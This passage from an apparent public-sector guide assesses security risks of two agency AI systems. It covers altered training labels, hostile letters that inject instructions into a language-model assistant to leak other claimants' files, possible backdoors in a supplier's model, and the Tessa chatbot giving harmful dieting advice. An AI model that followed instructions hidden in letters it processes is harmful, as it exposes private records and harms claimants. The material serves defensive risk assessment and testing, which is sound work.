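Altered labels are the least important of the three threats when ranked by the expected number of records exposed, but this measure excludes their main harm, which is to people whose records stay private.

The simplified System A flags every new claim in a group if at least 20% of the group's past claims had errors. If a group has 200 past claims, 30 of them with errors, its rate is 15%. An intruder who relabels ten approved claims as errors raises the rate to 40/200, or 20%, and System A starts flagging every new claim in the group. A hostile insider might do this to harm the group, though a fraud ring would normally want fewer flags.

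If the group files 600 claims a year, each flag delays payment by three weeks, and caseworkers wrongly refuse an extra 2% of flagged claims, the attack delays 600 payments and causes 12 people to be wrongly refused benefits. At a likelihood of 0.05, the expected harm is 30 delayed payments and 0.6 wrongful refusals a year. The extra scrutiny may also uncover genuine mistakes that caseworkers would otherwise have missed, which would keep the group's error rate high after the attack ends.

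No calculation can establish how many exposed addresses are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The assessor should report the two harms in separate columns and leave the comparison to the official, who is accountable for it. Some exposed records are also more harmful than others. Disclosing one woman's new address to a violent former husband could do more damage than disclosing 1,000 people's rent payments.

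### Ordinary attacks and attacks on models

The likelihoods in the table depend on whether real attackers use methods specific to machine learning, which is disputed. Much academic research on evasion uses gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers use simpler tactics and target the whole system, not just its model. When they examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had handled poorly, they found no evidence that anyone had used gradients. Most of the failures came from ordinary variation that the developers had not predicted.

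*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients and usually cannot query it, so they are more likely to make simple changes without feedback. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from attack tests on more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products. One was that testers do not need gradients to break an AI system.

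General breach statistics also point to ordinary attacks. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that 13% began with stolen credentials. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that software flaws were the most common entry point.

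These percentages are shares of known breaches, so the assessor cannot use them directly as annual likelihoods. If the agency had a 3% chance of a breach in any year, 31% of that would be about 0.9%. This is close to the 0.01 in the table, but it covers all the agency's software, so 0.01 may be too high for the serving software alone. However, the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Verizon warns that its data predates the latest AI models. Verizon also reports that attackers already use AI to cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Since 0.01 could be too high or too low, the assessor has reason to keep the whole range.

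The main reply is that incident records miss attacks that leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports a lack of research on deployed models. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, whereas most research on attacks concerns evasion. Victims could also easily mistake poisoning for an ordinary modelling error.

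Language-model assistants have also changed the dispute. The case studies in the 2023 paper concern spam and phishing detectors. Prompt injection through a letter to System B works only against language models, but the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or break in. If attackers prefer simple methods, they are more likely to use it. Evidence of how often they try it is still missing. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak don't provide it, because researchers found both and neither has a known victim.

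Altering labels is both an ordinary attack and an AI attack, since the thief uses a stolen password to change what a model learns. Smith and Ingram argue that intruders are moving from traditional aims, such as spreading through a network, to manipulating the outputs of AI systems. The agency should therefore not divide its budget between "ordinary" and "AI" security. It should fund patching and account protection first because the evidence for those attack routes is strongest. Better account protection also makes labels harder to alter, but neither measure stops a hostile letter.

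Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging attacks by the resources they require, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions. Judged by queries alone, its attack would have seemed to take little effort. The agency's testers should likewise record how long an attack took, because any claimant could manage a letter that takes an evening to write.

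### Numerical estimates and ratings

Many assessments use high, medium and low ratings instead of numbers. NIST assumes a "moderate" impact level in its draft overlay for predictive AI. NCSC-IE describes five scenarios in its risk assessment, including one in which intruders make water-quality monitors give false readings, but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

One good reason to prefer ratings is that agencies rarely have data on attack frequency, and a number based on guesses can look like a measurement. An official may remember "20,000 records" and forget that the range was 200 to 100,000. Another reason is that staff can agree on a rating in a short meeting.

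However, ratings can hide important differences. Suppose the agency rates likelihood as low below 5% and high above 30%, and impact as low below 1,000 exposed records and high above 100,000. The software flaw then has low likelihood and high impact, while the hostile letter has high likelihood and low impact. A common type of risk grid rates both as medium, although the expected number of exposed records differs by a factor of 200.

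Ratings can also conceal the benefit of a control. Cutting the flaw's likelihood from 1% to 0.1% would reduce expected exposures by 18,000 a year, but the likelihood would still be rated "low" and the overall risk "medium". Narrower bands could show the improvement, but with enough bands, staff would have to make the same numerical judgements that ratings were meant to spare them.

A rating is enough to choose a standard set of controls, which is how NIST uses it. An agency choosing between two controls needs numerical ranges and the reasons for them. If a range is too wide to settle the choice, the assessor should name the missing fact that would narrow it most.

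### Controls, tests and the decision

The agency first stops the serving software's account from searching the register. A small separate program now fetches one claim's details at a time and passes them to the serving software. An intruder in that software would see only the claims that passed through before staff cut off the intruder's access.

This makes response time part of the calculation. In *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommend measuring the time from the start of an incident to its containment. Fast detection is of little use if the alert waits all weekend for someone with the authority to act. If 1,000 claims pass through each day and containment takes five days, the intruder sees 5,000 records.

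At a likelihood of 0.01, that would leave an expected 50 records a year. But the separation might itself fail. With a 5% chance that an intruder gets past it to the full register, the expected number is

0.01 × (0.95 × 5,000 + 0.05 × 2,000,000) ≈ 1,050.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that 5%. The agency would gain more from testing the separation than from cutting the response time to four days.

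The table gives the controls and tests for all three threats. The numbers remain invented.

| Threat | Added control | Test before approval | Expected records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in serving software | Separate program passes on one claim at a time | Testers start with control of the serving machine and try to reach the register | 20,000 → 1,050 |
| Hostile letter | System B searches only files the claimant may see, unless the caseworker allows more | Testers write 40 new letters and read every draft and search log | 100 → 27 |
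| Altered labels | A second employee approves changes to closed claims | Staff try to change 20 outcomes from one test account | 10 → 10 |

The figure of 27 assumes that caseworkers allow the wider search for one letter in five. Two of the ten hostile letters would then get the wider search, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.93^2, or about 0.14. An attacker could write letters that give caseworkers a reason to allow the wider search, so the true figure could still be close to 100.

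The assessor estimates that requiring a second approval cuts the chance of a successful change from 0.05 to 0.01. This reduces expected payment delays from 30 to 6 a year and wrongful refusals from 0.6 to 0.12. The record count for altered labels does not change, because the thief can still read 200 files, so an agency that chose controls only by records exposed would have rejected the second approval.

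The official lets System A continue for 30 days while the agency builds the separation. After that, System A may run only if the testers have tried and failed to get past the separation. System B starts with 50 caseworkers. NCSC-IE takes a similar approach in its example of a department that builds its own assistant. A group of caseworkers tries the internal version first, a steering group approves each stage, and staff test a switch that can turn off each part of the system.

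The official signs a statement of the residual risk, which gives the ranges, lists the harms that the record count omits, and specifies which result would end the trial. For System B, one draft that quoted a stranger's file would be enough reason to switch retrieval off until staff understood the cause.

### One model shared by many agencies

An assessment of one agency cannot show what happens if its supplier's model fails at every agency using it at the same time. Suppose 40 agencies use the same language model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious breach through it. On average, 0.4 agencies a year would be breached, whether or not the breaches are connected.

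If the breaches are independent, the chance that ten or more agencies suffer one in the same year is less than one in 100 billion. If they all result from a single flaw in the shared model, the chance is 1%, and all 40 agencies would then need the same few specialists in the same week. Assessing the 40 agencies separately would produce the same results in both cases.

Thapa and colleagues argue that a compromise of a shared model could spread to many organisations in this way, but acknowledge that the evidence is sparse. Of the 226 sources they kept for their review, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 with the spread of failures between systems. They caution that these counts reflect what people have published, not how often incidents occur.

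Verizon reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, after a 60% rise in such breaches. This is good evidence that suppliers matter, but the figures do not separate failures of shared AI models from other third-party breaches.

Sharing one model also has advantages. Forty agencies can pay for much better testing together than any one of them could alone, and a single fix protects them all. If each agency chose a different model, the government would have to examine 40 models, some of them probably poor choices. Better testing might cut the annual chance of a breach from 1% to 0.5%, although any breach could still affect every agency.

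A central body should therefore keep a list of which agencies use which model and version, and run the most expensive tests once for all of them. Each agency still has to test its own permissions and documents, because a model that is harmless in one office can be dangerous in another. Each agency also needs a way to work without the model. The benefits agency could practise by having caseworkers write all their letters without it for a day and counting how many remain unfinished.

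### Evidence from a supplier that will not share its model

System B's supplier refuses to share the model's weights or training data. NIST's draft assumes that threat modelling and quality measures stay the same whether an organisation develops a system itself or buys it. The agency should therefore keep its standard of evidence and look for other ways to meet it.

NCSC-IE suggests asking suppliers for independent assurance reports, their record of installing security fixes, and a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The agency can add requests about the model.

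| What to ask for | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials and dates of past fixes | Whether a newly published flaw affects the service, and how fast the supplier usually reacts | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Independent security report, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 | How the supplier protects its computers and accounts | How the model responds to a hostile letter |
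| Full attack-test results, including failures | Which attacks someone has tried on which version | Whether other attacks would work |
| A test account and permission to attack it | How the model behaves with the agency's own documents | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| An outside specialist's inspection of the weights at the supplier's premises | Whether a scanner finds signs of a backdoor | Backdoors that the scanner misses |
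| Names of other companies that handle the data | Where letters and case files go | Whether those companies follow their contracts |

Thapa and colleagues consider the AI versions of these component lists immature. They also point out that records of a model's origin do not prove that it will behave safely. A supplier could document every dataset accurately and still sell a model that follows instructions contained in the letters it processes.

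The contract should forbid the supplier from training models on the agency's letters and require prompt notice of security incidents. If the training restriction depends on a setting, someone has to keep checking that setting. NCSC-IE's example of a department using a browser-based assistant includes a monthly check that the opt-out from model training is still active, in case an update has reset it.

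The supplier may have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests, because weights are valuable and training data may contain other people's confidential information. An inspection by an outside specialist meets both concerns, so refusing that too should count against the supplier. The assessor should then record the missing evidence as "not established" and assume that the model could contain a backdoor. System B could still draft general letters if it had no access to case files.

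Refusing to give notice of new model versions is more serious than refusing to share weights, because the agency's test results could go out of date without its knowledge.

### Events that reopen the assessment

The official's approval covers the systems as the assessor found them. Certain changes should reopen the assessment even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Event | Example | What to reassess |
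|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier updates System B's language model | Hostile letters and leaks of other people's files |
| New data source | System A starts using employers' wage reports | Who can alter the data, and how much it affects scores |
| New permission | System B may change payment dates | The whole list of threats, since System B is now an agent |
| New linked system | The register connects to health records | The number and sensitivity of records within reach |
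| New standing instructions | A developer rewrites System B's system prompt | Hostile letters, including ones that failed before |
| Newly exploited flaw | Attackers start using a flaw in the serving software | Signs of a break-in, and the likelihood estimate |

NCSC-IE recommends retesting after major patches, model updates and changes to system prompts. NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves.

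In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after a move to a generative AI system led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE's risk assessment attributes the incident to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. No attacker was involved, but the same shortcomings would also leave a new security weakness undetected.

The agency cannot repeat the full assessment every time it retrains System A, so each month staff run a fixed set of tests on the new version and compare its flags with those of older versions. They reopen the assessment if a test fails, if the flags for any group change sharply, or if someone has changed the model type or a data source. Even if none of these happens, the approval expires after 12 months because attackers' methods change.

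The people who make a change may not know that an assessment exists, so the agency should put these events on the form that staff already complete before releasing software, and block the release until the assessor has responded. The form will not catch changes the supplier makes, so for System B, staff can send the same 20 invented letters to the model every morning and compare the drafts with earlier ones. Some variation is normal, but a sudden change across most of the drafts is a reason to ask the supplier what it has altered and to repeat the attack tests.
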